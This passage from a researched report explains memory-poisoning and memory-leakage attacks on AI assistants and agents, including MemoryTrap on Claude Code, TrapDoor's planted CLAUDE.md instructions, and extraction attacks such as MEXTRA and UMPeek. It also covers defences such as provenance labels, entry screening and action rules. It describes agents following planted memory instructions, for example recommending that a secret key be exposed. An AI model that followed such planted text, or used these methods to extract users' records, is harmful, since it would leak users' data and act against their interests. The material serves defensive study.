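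Microsoft counted attempts, not successful changes to memory. It gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many later answers changed, and says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. It illustrated a successful attack with an invented website that ended up as a trusted source in an assistant's stored memories, which makes the method credible but doesn't show how often the 31 companies succeeded. The number of companies is probably too low, because the researchers looked at links in email and most of the buttons would be on websites.

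The practice is easy to copy. Microsoft traced it to free tools such as CiteMET, ready-made code that adds the buttons to a website. Promoters advertise these tools as a way to get cited by AI assistants, much as earlier tools were advertised as a way to rank higher in search results. Some of the businesses may not have thought of this as an attack. It could still help a real attacker, because many of the sites have comment sections, and an assistant that trusts a site might also trust a malicious comment on it.

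Microsoft says it has added protections to its Copilot assistant and that, in several cases, it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Such links can also open other assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, and Microsoft's findings are little evidence of how well those are protected. Blocking new notes also does not remove the ones an assistant has already saved, which the user has to find and delete.

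### A software package that rewrote Claude Code's memory

Other programs on a developer's computer can change Claude Code's memory files. Researchers at Cisco used this to plant false instructions there, and called the attack MemoryTrap. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (14 April 2026) described the attack as recently disclosed.

The attack started when a developer asked Claude Code to set up a project from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the developer agreed. JavaScript packages can run code during installation, a well-known risk unrelated to AI. The attacker's code overwrote the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. It also changed a global setting so that more of the attacker's text was added to the model's input with each request. If the developer had turned automatic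 memory off, the code turned it back on at each launch.

Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a set phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. The researchers then planted false security rules and asked where to store a secret key for an outside service. Claude Code recommended putting the key in the project's shared source code, where anyone with access could read it, and gave no warning.

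This attacker needs far more access than Rehberger's did. Someone who can already run code on a developer's machine can steal passwords immediately, without using the agent's memory. Poisoning the memory adds a slower kind of damage, in which the agent keeps giving bad advice across projects after the malicious program has finished. Help Net Security says the attack could also spread between users, but Cisco's published demonstration covers one user's machine.

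In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded these files into the system prompt, the instructions a model treats as most authoritative. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, Idan Habler, one of the researchers, calls this the right fix for the attack path they found.

A malicious package can still write to the files. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, that scripts running as that user may change settings and memories, and that users must check the packages they install. This position is defensible because such a script could alter most other programs too. But a developer who finds and deletes a bad package may not think to check what it wrote in the agent's notes.

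### Evidence of criminal use

In November 2026, IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reported that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations still came from security researchers. This was the judgement of David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, not a count of attacks. He also pointed out that an attack may involve no malware or stolen password for ordinary security tools to find. Criminals could therefore be using the method more than reports suggest.

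Public warnings rely heavily on demonstrations. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a travel page leads an assistant to recommend a planted booking service a month later. The article says researchers have shown such attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it names no victim.

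The clearest criminal case so far involves the files that coding agents read at start-up. In May 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported on TrapDoor, a campaign that used more than 34 malicious software packages to steal passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Some of the packages also wrote to CLAUDE.md and to .cursorrules, a similar file for the coding tool Cursor. The attacker separately proposed adding such files to popular open-source AI projects. The files contained hidden instructions to run a "security scan" that collected secrets and sent them out.

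The security company Socket, which analysed the campaign, thinks the attacker was probably testing whether such files could get into projects through the normal contribution process. Nobody has reported how many assistants read the files or followed the instructions in them. TrapDoor shows that criminals have tried to plant lasting instructions for AI agents, but not that the attempt worked. The malware used several conventional ways to stay on a machine as well, so its author wasn't relying on the agents.

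Other criminals have tampered with coding agents' settings files. According to Tenable, the Mini Shai-Hulud worm and a variant called Miasma add a command to these files that starts the malware whenever a session begins. The agent's software, not the model, runs the command, so the attack works even if the model would have refused to help. It is better classed as ordinary malware that uses an agent to restart than as memory poisoning.

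Add-ons for the agent OpenClaw are harder to classify. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) examines one called devinism, whose installer writes reminders into two files that OpenClaw loads in every session. The reminders may remain after the add-on is deleted. Devinism's creator calls it a harmless demonstration. Another add-on, wake-up, tells the agent to follow a set of instructions every four hours and to recruit other agents. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 add-ons, lists what appears to be the same add-on among 49 that are likely malicious and says it poisons the agent's memory. VirusTotal thinks it looks more like an art project or social experiment.

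Most of the clearly criminal add-ons that VirusTotal describes do not target memory. VirusTotal linked 314 malicious add-ons to a single account, and their set-up instructions included downloading and running a program. On a Mac, the add-on it analysed in detail installed software that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

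## How private information leaks from memory

An attacker may also want to steal accurate information from an assistant's memory. The law firm's assistant might store a client's lowest acceptable settlement, a lawyer's medical appointments and notes on an unannounced merger. Outsiders can sometimes extract such entries without direct access to the database.

### How an entry gets out

For an entry to leak through the assistant, the memory software has to retrieve it into the model's input, and the assistant then has to produce something an outsider can see. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, write this path as

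$$\mathcal{S} \to z \to x \to y \to o$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the store, $z$ the entries the software selects, $x$ the input it builds from them, $y$ the result of running the agent, and $o$ the part an outsider can see. The visible part may be an answer, the details the agent sends to a tool, or a choice it makes on the user's behalf.

Huang and colleagues call the entries an assistant retrieves to answer a question internal exposure, and the entries its answer reveals external leakage. If $V_j$ is the set of entries that leak in response to the attacker's $j$-th request, the total leak after $n$ requests is $\left|\bigcup_{j=1}^{n} V_j\right|$. This counts each entry once, so an attacker gains nothing from requests that leak the same entries again. In their tests, agents with memory leaked nearly everything they retrieved, while systems that search documents often leaked some of what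 they retrieved, but not all of it. Counting only exact copies missed some leaks that an attacker could have used.

### Several users with one store

When several users share a memory store, other users' entries can enter the model's input if they resemble an attacker's request. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduces MEXTRA, an attack that requires only the ability to send requests. The paper tests it on two agents that ran on GPT-4o, each with 200 past requests in its memory. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patients, and its stored requests came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. RAP shops in WebShop, a simulated online store.

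Each malicious request asked for the earlier examples in a form that the agent could produce. RAP can only search and click, so the attack made it type other users' requests into the search box. Thirty malicious requests extracted 50 of EHRAgent's 200 stored requests and 26 of RAP's. When the malicious requests didn't specify the form, the numbers fell to 36 and 6.

The number of records extracted depended heavily on how the software searched its memory. EHRAgent compares requests by counting the letters that differ, and switching it to comparing embeddings cut the number from 50 to 20. Switching RAP from embeddings to counting letters raised its number from 26 to 46. This is probably because rewording a request changes its letters more than its meaning, so a search by embeddings tends to return the same records for each new version. Attackers who know this can add a different topic to each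 request. With 50 requests, this increased the number of different records RAP retrieved from 35 to 84, although many of those did not leak.

Neither agent kept its users' records separate, and the paper acknowledges that doing so would limit the attack. Many newer models also resist such direct requests. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, April 2026) put details such as phone and bank account numbers into the context of five recent models, then asked for them with prompts in the style of MEXTRA. Claude Opus 4.6 revealed none, and GPT-5.4 revealed 19.64% at the first attempt.

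In the SPORE attack, the attacker asks the model for a slightly altered copy of the secret and then works out the original, with up to 20 guesses. The attack succeeded at the first attempt 70.36% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.46% on GPT-5.4. A model that refuses a direct request may therefore still reveal the information. But the secrets were in the model's input from the start, so the test doesn't show that an outsider could make the system retrieve a stranger's entry from memory. The attacker also needs some way to check the guesses.

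### Separate stores and a malicious tool

Giving each user a separate store stops MEXTRA, because the attacker's requests then search only the attacker's own entries. It doesn't stop leaks through a tool, because the victim's own agent searches the victim's store.

Suppose a lawyer's AI agent uses an outside service to look up court dates, and the service replies with text about divorce. Many agents search their memory for entries related to what they just received, so the agent retrieves the lawyer's notes on her divorce clients. If the service also gets the agent to include those notes in its next call, it receives them. The memory database's access checks all pass, because the agent read the lawyer's own entries with her permission.

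*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) presents an attack of this kind. It shares the name SPORE with the attack by Cui and colleagues, but the two are unrelated. The attacker runs a tool that victims have added to their agents and can change the tool's replies at any time. The attacker can practise on their own account but can't see the victim's memory or the agent's hidden instructions.

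A simple version of the attack put the malicious instruction and the topic in the same reply. This worked poorly because the instruction's wording also affected the memory search, which kept finding the same entries. Gao and colleagues instead sent the instruction once, so that it stayed in the conversation, and then sent topics alone. A program chose each new topic to reach parts of the memory that earlier topics had missed.

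In the main tests, an agent running on GPT-5-mini retrieved three entries at a time from a memory of 200 records from HealthCareMagic, a collection of medical conversations.

| User requests that called the tool | What the user did next | Records extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | – | 80.0% |
| 1 | Asked unrelated questions in the same session | 14.0% |
| 5 | Asked unrelated questions in the same sessions | 25.0% |
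| 20 | Asked unrelated questions in the same sessions | 47.0% |
| 1 | Asked 200 routine questions in new sessions | 76.5% |

The paper describes the first test as having unlimited triggers, meaning the user calls the tool as often as the attacker wants. In the other tests, the attack left instructions in the conversation or in memory that made the agent call the tool again during unrelated requests. Without such instructions, twenty calls to a tool would reveal far less than 47.0% of the records.

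In the first test, only 61.5% of the user's requests got a proper answer, so a real user might have noticed that something was wrong. The attack also worked less reliably on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, where it extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of the test records. Only three of these six results exceeded 50%, although the paper says that most did. Even the lowest result amounts to 59 medical records. If the tool requires users to log in, the attacker may also be able to match the records to names.

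Remembered details can reach outside services without any attack. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may use a person's location or diet from memory to write a better web search, which sends those details to the search provider.

### Inferring traits from an agent's choices

An agent can reveal a fact about its user without stating it. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (September 2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues consider an outsider the agent is meant to deal with, such as a supplier or a colleague. The outsider makes only ordinary requests, never asks about the agent's memory, and sees only its answers and actions.

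Suppose an outsider asks a lawyer's agent to suggest a restaurant, and it picks a vegetarian one. That could be chance. Suppose one person in ten is vegetarian, and the agent chooses a vegetarian option 90% of the time for vegetarians and 20% of the time for everyone else. Each vegetarian choice then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so after $n$ such choices the odds that the lawyer is vegetarian are

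$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 4.5^{\,n}$$

This corresponds to a probability of 33% after one choice, 69% after two and 91% after three. The calculation assumes that each choice is separate evidence, which would be false if the outsider asked the same question three times. The study's attack, UMPeek, therefore changes the task, for example from choosing a restaurant to ordering catering. It drops any explanation that a later choice contradicts.

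Li and colleagues tested UMPeek on four collections of personalised tasks, with three memory programs and the model Qwen3-14B. After up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek recovered the stored facts with an F1 score of 0.619, where 1 is perfect. The best of seven other attacks scored 0.100, but several of those were designed to extract stored text, which is hidden in this setting. A fairer comparison is with a version of UMPeek that asked a similar number of questions from a fixed list. On a smaller set of tasks, UMPeek scored 0.651 and the fixed-list version scored 0.281, so most of the advantage came from choosing each question based on earlier answers.

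The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, which the researchers filled with conversations from invented users. With at most three requests per user, UMPeek averaged an F1 score of 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the next best attack. These tests covered only 20 facts per service, and the researchers had first confirmed that the service remembered each one. The scores therefore don't show how likely a given detail in a user's history is to leak.

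Storing summaries instead of full conversations makes it harder to extract a user's exact words from memory. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which keeping only key facts cut the exact extraction of planted secrets by 64 to 76%. But summaries keep the user's preferences, which shape the agent's choices, so those choices can still reveal the preferences.

Checking each answer separately gave limited protection. After 16 follow-ups, UMPeek kept about 65% of its undefended score against a defence that screens answers for inappropriate disclosure, and about 90% against one that considers how the requester might use an answer. A stronger defence compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without its memory, and withholds choices that reveal too much. It lowered the average F1 score to 0.187, but it also made the agent less useful, with a score of 0.482 on one set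 of multiple-choice tasks, compared with 0.664 under the first defence. Some loss is hard to avoid, because a personalised choice has to differ from the one the agent would make without its memory.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What gets out | Effect of separate stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store | Ordinary use of the same agent | Other users' stored requests | Stops the attack |
| Malicious tool | Control of a tool the victim's agent calls | The victim's own entries | None |
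| Observable choices | Ordinary dealings with the victim's agent | Preferences and traits | None |

### Limiting what the agent can retrieve and send

Memory software should check permissions before it searches. For a user $u$ working on a purpose $p$, it would search only

$$M_{u,p} = \{\, m \in M : u \text{ may use } m \text{ for } p \,\}$$

where $M$ is the whole memory. Some software might instead search everything and then remove forbidden entries from the five best matches. If all five belong to a colleague, the lawyer gets an empty result, even though she may have useful notes further down the list. The gap could also hint that someone else at the firm is working on the same company. Leaving the decision to the model is riskier still, because by then the forbidden entry is already in its input.

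Memory should be separated by purpose because one person can have information that should stay apart. A lawyer with two competing clients, for example, needs a separate store for each. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a separate memory for each project, and OpenAI offers project-only memory in ChatGPT. Separation also limits what a malicious tool can extract. If the agent that looks up court dates can open only the scheduling notes, the tool can't get settlement figures from it. An outsider can't infer those figures from the agent's choices either, because the figures never influence what it does.

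A second check can limit what leaves the agent. The court-date service needs a case number and the name of a court, so software between the agent and the service can block everything else. Gao and colleagues recommend restricting each tool to the types of record it needs. They didn't test this, but they did test two defences that rely on language models. Telling the agent not to send private data reduced extraction from 80.0% to 32.5%, and having another model filter the tool's replies reduced it to 54.0%. A fixed software rule applies no matter how a request is worded. However, it can't protect medical history from a tool that needs it, and it does little if the tool accepts free text.

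### Encryption and short retention

Encrypting a memory store has the same limit as encrypting an adapter. The service decrypts entries before using them, so encryption doesn't stop the three attacks above. Keeping content encrypted can also prevent a service from using it. Anthropic encrypts Claude's stored memories, and it says that users at organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't search past chats because the content is encrypted.

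A vector database needs to protect its embeddings as well as its text. Li and colleagues cite attacks that recover information from exposed embeddings, so encrypting only the text could still let an attacker recover much of its meaning.

Keeping entries for a shorter time leaves less to steal, but leaks may not fall in proportion. In the MEXTRA tests, 30 requests extracted 59 entries from EHRAgent when its memory held 500, and 31 when it held 50. The memory with 90% fewer entries leaked only 47% fewer, because the same number of requests extracted a larger share of them. Expired entries are safe from later attacks if no copies survive.

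### What deletion removes

Deleting an entry from the main store may leave its content in a summary, a search index or a backup. To find every copy, the software has to record which summaries and embeddings it made from which entry. If one of the ten conversations behind a summary is deleted, the software has to rewrite the summary from the other nine. It also has to keep a list of deletions and apply it after restoring any backup, or an old backup will bring the entry back.

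In Claude and ChatGPT, a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, so the user has to delete both to remove the information. Anthropic and OpenAI say they remove deleted chats from their systems within 30 days, although OpenAI makes exceptions for legal reasons and for data it has separated from the user's identity.

| What the user does | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | A separately saved memory may remain | Memories made from the chat remain |
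| Deletes a memory | The original chat remains; logs may last up to 30 days | The memory goes; the user deletes the chat separately |
| Switches memory off | Past chats remain | "Pause" keeps existing memories; "Reset" permanently deletes them |
| Uses a temporary or incognito chat | Creates no memories, but can use existing ones | Creates no memories |

In the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation also removed its content from the memory summary within 24 hours. In the new version, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates to 25 August 2026, related memories stay until the user deletes them individually. Someone used to the old version could delete a sensitive chat and wrongly assume that the related memories were gone too. The new version does let users read and delete memories by topic.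 By default it doesn't save information about subjects such as health or religion, and it never saves government ID or financial account numbers.

OpenAI says that if a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. Turning off only the chat history setting schedules details drawn from past chats for deletion within 30 days but leaves the chats themselves. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

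With a business account, an administrator can also obtain the information. The law firm's administrator can't open a lawyer's individual memories in Claude, but can export them, along with incognito chats. If the administrator turns memory off for the whole firm, Anthropic deletes everyone's memories immediately, but a file exported earlier would still contain them.

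## Controlling what is written to memory and what it can influence

Even if each user's memory is kept separate, an assistant can save something false in it. Say the law firm pays a translation agency every month. While looking up the agency's prices, the assistant reads a web page claiming that the agency has changed banks, and saves the new account number. Six weeks later, a bookkeeper asks it to pay an invoice from the agency. The assistant retrieves the number and prepares to send the money to a thief. Software or a person could intervene at several points in this process.

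### Restricting who can write

The firm could let the assistant save notes only from what staff type, not from web pages, emails or attachments. This would keep the false account number out of memory. It would also stop the assistant from remembering a deadline that a client changed by email, and much of the value of memory lies in details like that.

Limiting direct access to the store is less burdensome. *Membrane* (2026) compares two attackers on a different kind of memory, in which a safety filter keeps examples of harmful and harmless requests. One attacker made 20% of the additions malicious but had to go through the filter's ordinary learning process. The share of attacks that got past the filter rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, and the filter wrongly refused 15.4% of harmless requests. The other attacker could write directly to the store, and wrongful refusals reached 32.1%.

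Write restrictions fail when a permitted writer passes on someone else's text. The law firm's assistant is allowed to write to the bookkeeper's memory, so the restrictions don't stop it from passing on the false number.

### Provenance that survives summarising

Signing memory entries has the same limit as signing model files. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that an attacker who takes over a permitted plug-in can give false entries a valid signature. In the payment case, the assistant itself would sign the entry. A useful provenance label therefore has to record the web page the content came from, as well as the assistant that wrote the entry.

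Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a memory that does this. Each entry lists its parents, meaning the earlier entries that were in the model's input when it wrote the new one. It also has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from an outside source). The software calculates the level of a new entry $c$ as

$$\mathrm{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \mathrm{trust}(p)$$

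where $P_c$ is the set of parents and $w(p,c)$ estimates, from 0 to 1, how much parent $p$ influenced the new entry. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the influence exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The new entry is therefore as untrusted as its least trusted influential parent.

This matters because a summary may leave out where its information came from. If the memory program condenses ten notes about suppliers into one paragraph without keeping their labels, every later check will treat the false account number as genuine. The same problem arises if the program merges the false number with an old, accurate note about the agency's address. Giving the merged note the worst label among its sources marks it as untrusted, whereas averaging the labels would let one false detail go unnoticed among many true ones.

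Ouyang and Hou tested this with an agent that summarised an outside document in one session and used only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, although 20 trials can't rule out a true rate as high as 16%. In separate tests with scripted attacks, signatures alone stopped entries from unregistered writers but not false information that had passed through a summary.

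The label can still disappear if a language model estimates the influence. In one of the paper's scripted examples, the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite, so the fifth estimate is $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$. This is below the example's threshold of 0.3, so the software ignores the untrusted parent and treats the entry as trusted. A lower threshold keeps the label for longer but may mark more harmless entries as untrusted. The default settings also trust an entry with no recorded parent, so the check fails if an agent leaves out the source.

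### Screening new entries

Many filters search for text that gives the model an instruction. A false account number contains no instruction and looks exactly like a real one, so a filter can identify it only by comparing it with another source, such as the agency's past invoices.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* introduces GhostWriter, an attack that plants false memories through ordinary-looking emails and calendar invitations. The researchers tested it in 16 scenarios on five memory programs and four language models. Without a defence, the programs stored the malicious content about 98% of the time, and the agents acted on it about 60% of the time. Each attack had two versions, one worded as an instruction and the other as a fact or polite request. When asked to look for prompt injection, GPT-5.4-mini detected 85% of the instructions but only 6% of the milder versions. DataFilter, a model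 trained to find prompt injection, detected no attacks of either kind. Dash and colleagues also found that prompt-injection defences gave incomplete protection on MPBench.

The paper's own defence, AM-Sentry, screens entries before the memory program stores them and again when it retrieves them. The storage policy has three levels. The loosest asks a language model whether the entry is likely to be useful. The middle level has the model score the entry's usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, type $t$ and origin $o$, and then calculates

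$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t\,(1-o)$$

The middle level stores an entry if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$, the measure of danger, is below 0.6. An instruction has $t = 1$ and an untrusted sender has $o = 0.2$, so an instruction from such a sender has a $V$ of 0.8, and the policy rejects it. Contact information has $t = 0.1$, so if the model puts the agency's new account number in that category, $V$ is only 0.08. The number is also useful for paying the agency, so with $u = 1$ its $U$ is at least 0.6, even if the model gives it the lowest reliability score, and the middle level would store it.

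The strictest level should stop the malicious entry. The model scores seven items, including whether the entry could cause harm, whether it overrides sensitive data and whether its source is trustworthy. A low score on the harm item means the model judges the entry harmful, and the entry is rejected immediately. Even if the model misses the harm, zeros for sensitive data and source limit the final score to 0.4. That is the pass mark, and the entry would reach it only with full marks on the other four items. A second model then looks for signs that the malicious text has manipulated the first.

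The strictest level reduced the share of attacks stored in memory to an average of 15% across GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash. On Llama 3.1 8B, 77% of attacks were still stored, apparently because the long checklist was too hard for the small model to follow. The middle level never reduced the share below 70% on GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini-2.5-Flash.

A-MEM, one of the five memory programs, lost little usefulness. The F1 score for its answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on the affected models under the strictest level or with the retrieval screen. ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks, lost more as the policy became stricter. The test used a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, so it provides little evidence about rare but legitimate changes, such as a supplier switching banks.

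In *MemPoison*, Wang and colleagues compared a wider range of defences. With no defence, the models showed the attacker's intended behaviour 62.55% of the time. Prompt-injection defences and programs that clean up stored text generally reduced this to between 27% and 33%, and the best method reduced it to 10.70%. That method barely changed accuracy on ordinary tasks (94.40% to 93.77%).

Forcepoint, the security company behind the travel-page scenario, has proposed risk scoring as a protection for agent memory. Because this is a vendor's proposal, a company should ask for independent test results before relying on it.

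False alarms do less harm with quarantine, because the software keeps a suspicious entry where the agent can't use it until someone has checked it, rather than discarding it. A false alarm would then only delay the translation agency's real change of bank. However, someone has to review the quarantined entries, and they won't include any entry that never triggered an alarm.

### Asking the user

A person can often verify information that a filter can't. If the assistant asks the bookkeeper before saving the new account number, she can phone the agency on a number she already has to confirm it. The request needs to show the source, the old account number and the new one, because "Update supplier details?" alone gives her no reason to be suspicious.

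People are more likely to approve requests carelessly when they receive many of them. If the assistant asks 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the bookkeeper will see one about once a working year. By then she may have been approving everything for months. It is therefore better for the assistant to ask only about changes to bank details or standing instructions than about every saved preference.

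Careless approval can be worse than no approval, because it may label a false entry as more trustworthy. Ouyang and Hou's system, for example, treats entries that the user has explicitly authorised as trusted, so one careless click could get the false account number past the later checks. The system can also ask the user before a sensitive action, but the tests involved no real users, so there is no evidence of how often people would notice the problem.

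### Checking entries when the agent retrieves them

A retrieval check can catch entries that got past the first screen or entered the memory before screening began. AM-Sentry's version removes entries that are irrelevant to the request, give instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. The last two rules should remove the false account number if its provenance label has survived. With this check and the strictest storage policy, GhostWriter succeeded less than 12% of the time on average on three models and 20% on Llama.

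Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, take a different approach and compare the retrieved entries with one another. For each entry $m_i$, a language model works out separately how that entry would lead it to handle the request. The software gives each resulting chain of reasoning a score $s_i$ for how far it departs from the others, and keeps only

$$M_{\text{val}} = \{\, m_i \in M_r : s_i \le \tau \,\}$$

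where $M_r$ is the set of retrieved entries. It saves the rejected reasoning in a second store of "lessons". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles a past mistake.

The table shows results against AgentPoison, the attack that adds false records directly to the store. DPR and REALM are retrieval methods. Each arrow goes from the result with no defence to the result with A-MemGuard. The last column gives the change in accuracy on ordinary requests, in percentage points.

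| Agent | Health records: false record retrieved | Health records: attack succeeded | General questions: attack succeeded | Ordinary accuracy (health / general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 36.0% → 23.3% | −11.7 / +13.7 |
| Llama, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 48.1% → 42.9% | +1.3 / +14.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 28.2% → 18.0% | −1.5 / +6.2 |
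| Llama, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.4% | 53.8% → 34.4% | −9.7 / −5.3 |

A-MemGuard's abstract reports that the defence cuts attack success by over 95%, but this fits the retrieval figures better than the outcomes. With the defence, 6% to 43% of attacks still succeeded. Some of these counted successes may have been ordinary mistakes, since the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent with DPR had an attack success rate of 36% on general questions but a false-record retrieval rate of only 20%. Against the attack by Dong and colleagues, in which an ordinary user poisons a shared memory, A-MemGuard reduced the success rate from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% on Llama.

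The method works better when it has more entries to compare. In one set of tests on health records, the attack succeeded 42.1% of the time when the agent retrieved two entries and 4.3% when it retrieved eight. Sunil and colleagues found the opposite for an agent without this check.

In the payment case, A-MemGuard would help only if the memory also held entries about earlier payments to the old account. If the false number is the only entry about the agency's bank, there is nothing to compare it with. An adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the comparison in that situation. *When Agents Remember Too Much* argues that the approach doesn't work for stored facts at all, because they don't lead to comparable chains of reasoning. And if the agency really had changed banks, the correct new number would stand out from the older entries.

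False alarms could be a serious problem. *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that A-MemGuard caught 75.6% of the poisoned entries an agent retrieved but also flagged 44.9% of the harmless ones. If one retrieved entry in 100 were poisoned, A-MemGuard would flag about 452 of every 1,000 entries, and fewer than eight of those would be poisoned.

In *SMSR* (2026), a simpler check in the style of A-MemGuard let through only 3.8% of attacks. It compared the agent's answer with the one the model would give without its memory, and used the model's answer without memory if the two differed. But the questions were about the policies of an invented company, which the model couldn't have known. The check always flagged the false answers, and it would presumably flag many true ones too. *SMSR*'s proposed defence let through 8.0% of attacks, but it comes with a mathematical limit on the attacker's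 success under certain assumptions.

The two kinds of screening also differ in overhead. *MEMSAD* (2026) estimates that its check takes about 2 milliseconds per new entry, while a comparison like A-MemGuard's adds work to every request. Using both would cover entries that one alone misses.

### Limiting the actions an entry can justify

The firm can protect the payment most reliably with a rule on the payment itself, such as requiring the recipient's account number to come from its approved supplier list or a new instruction from the bookkeeper. The assistant can still remember and mention what it read on the web page, but it can't send money on that basis.

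Ouyang and Hou's system enforces rules like this outside the model. Before a sensitive action, it checks where each important detail came from. If the account number came only from the web page, the system refuses the payment. If a trusted bill contains a different number, the system makes the payment with that number instead.

The researchers tested this on six simulated banking tasks, with an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned. The attacker succeeded in all six tasks without a defence and in none with the rule. The agent completed the user's own task in two of the six cases without a defence, in two with simple refusal and in four with substitution. The false details arrived during the same session rather than from memory, and the researchers supplied the trusted bills themselves. A real company would have to keep its supplier list accurate and stop the assistant from editing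 it.

Blocking too broadly stops an agent from doing legitimate work. In another test, one rule refused every sensitive action whenever the model's input contained untrusted text, and it blocked all 13 legitimate actions. Checking each detail separately allowed nine of them and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. Ouyang and Hou also describe a stricter setting that refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded source. This setting closes one of the gaps in their default settings, but it also blocked a reminder to send an email, even though the user had given the agent that reminder directly.

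Limiting an assistant's actions doesn't prevent harm from its answers. If a planted note makes the assistant recommend a dishonest supplier, the software has no payment to block until a person acts on the advice. Screening and retrieval checks are the main protection against this kind of harm.

### Expiry, audit and rollback

An expiry date limits how long a false entry can do harm. If unconfirmed notes from the web expired after 30 days, the account number would have been gone before the bookkeeper's request. But an attack may succeed on the first day, and the agent may have copied the number into a newer entry that expires later. Expiry dates also remove useful facts. *MemGuard* (2026) presents a more selective method that records how reliable each entry has proved and retires entries that are out of date or conflict with others. Agents using it did better than with the best earlier method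 in all 16 combinations of model and test, but it was designed to improve reliability, and the tests didn't include attackers.

An audit has to cover more than one session because, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, the poisoned write and its later retrieval happen in different sessions, and each looks normal there. The firm's log therefore needs to link each payment to the entries the assistant retrieved for it, and each entry to its source. Ouyang and Hou use a log in which nobody can alter or remove a record without detection. When a memory entry is deleted, the log adds a record of the deletion. The log contains fingerprints of the entries, so in principle the firm could still erase the text for privacy.

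Rollback returns the memory to an earlier state. Restoring a complete copy from before the web page visit would remove the false number, but also six weeks of genuine notes. With good provenance records, the firm could instead delete only the false entry and everything derived from it. According to Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*, a vendor's comparison, OWASP's Agent Memory Guard offers both quarantine and rollback. Audit and rollback cannot recover the money already paid, so they are mainly useful for preventing a second payment.

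### Combining the checks

The earlier example gave a 92% chance of at least one harmful action in ten sessions. It assumed probabilities of 0.95 for writing the false entry, 0.5 for retrieving it and 0.6 for acting on it. A gate that stops 80% of poisoned writes lowers the first probability to 0.19, and the chance becomes

$$0.19 \times (1 - 0.7^{10}) \approx 0.18$$

or about 18%. Now suppose the software also blocks 80% of harmful actions. The probability of acting on a retrieved entry falls from 0.6 to 0.12, so the chance of harm in any one session, once the entry is in memory, is $0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.06$. Over ten sessions, this gives

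$$0.19 \times (1 - 0.94^{10}) \approx 0.09$$

or about 9%. Blocking actions without the write gate would leave the chance at 44%. The write gate has to succeed only once, whereas the action check faces a new attempt in each session.

This comparison assumes that the action check can catch an attack in one session and miss it in the next, as a language model might. A fixed rule covers the same attacks in every session. If it covers 80% of attacks and always stops those, it reduces the chance to 18% by itself and to about 4% with the write gate.

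The assumed 80% is close to what AM-Sentry's strictest policy achieved on three of the models. On Llama, where 77% of the attacks reached memory, the ten-session chance would still be about 75%.

An attacker can also try more than once. If five web pages each have a 0.19 chance of planting the entry, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.81^5$, or about 65%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better. Pulipaka and colleagues let their attack adapt to a model's protective instructions and found that such instructions weren't dependable and that their effectiveness varied between models. A detector that reads the model's internal values separated poisoned documents from clean ones with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Nobody has tested AM-Sentry against attackers who know how it works.

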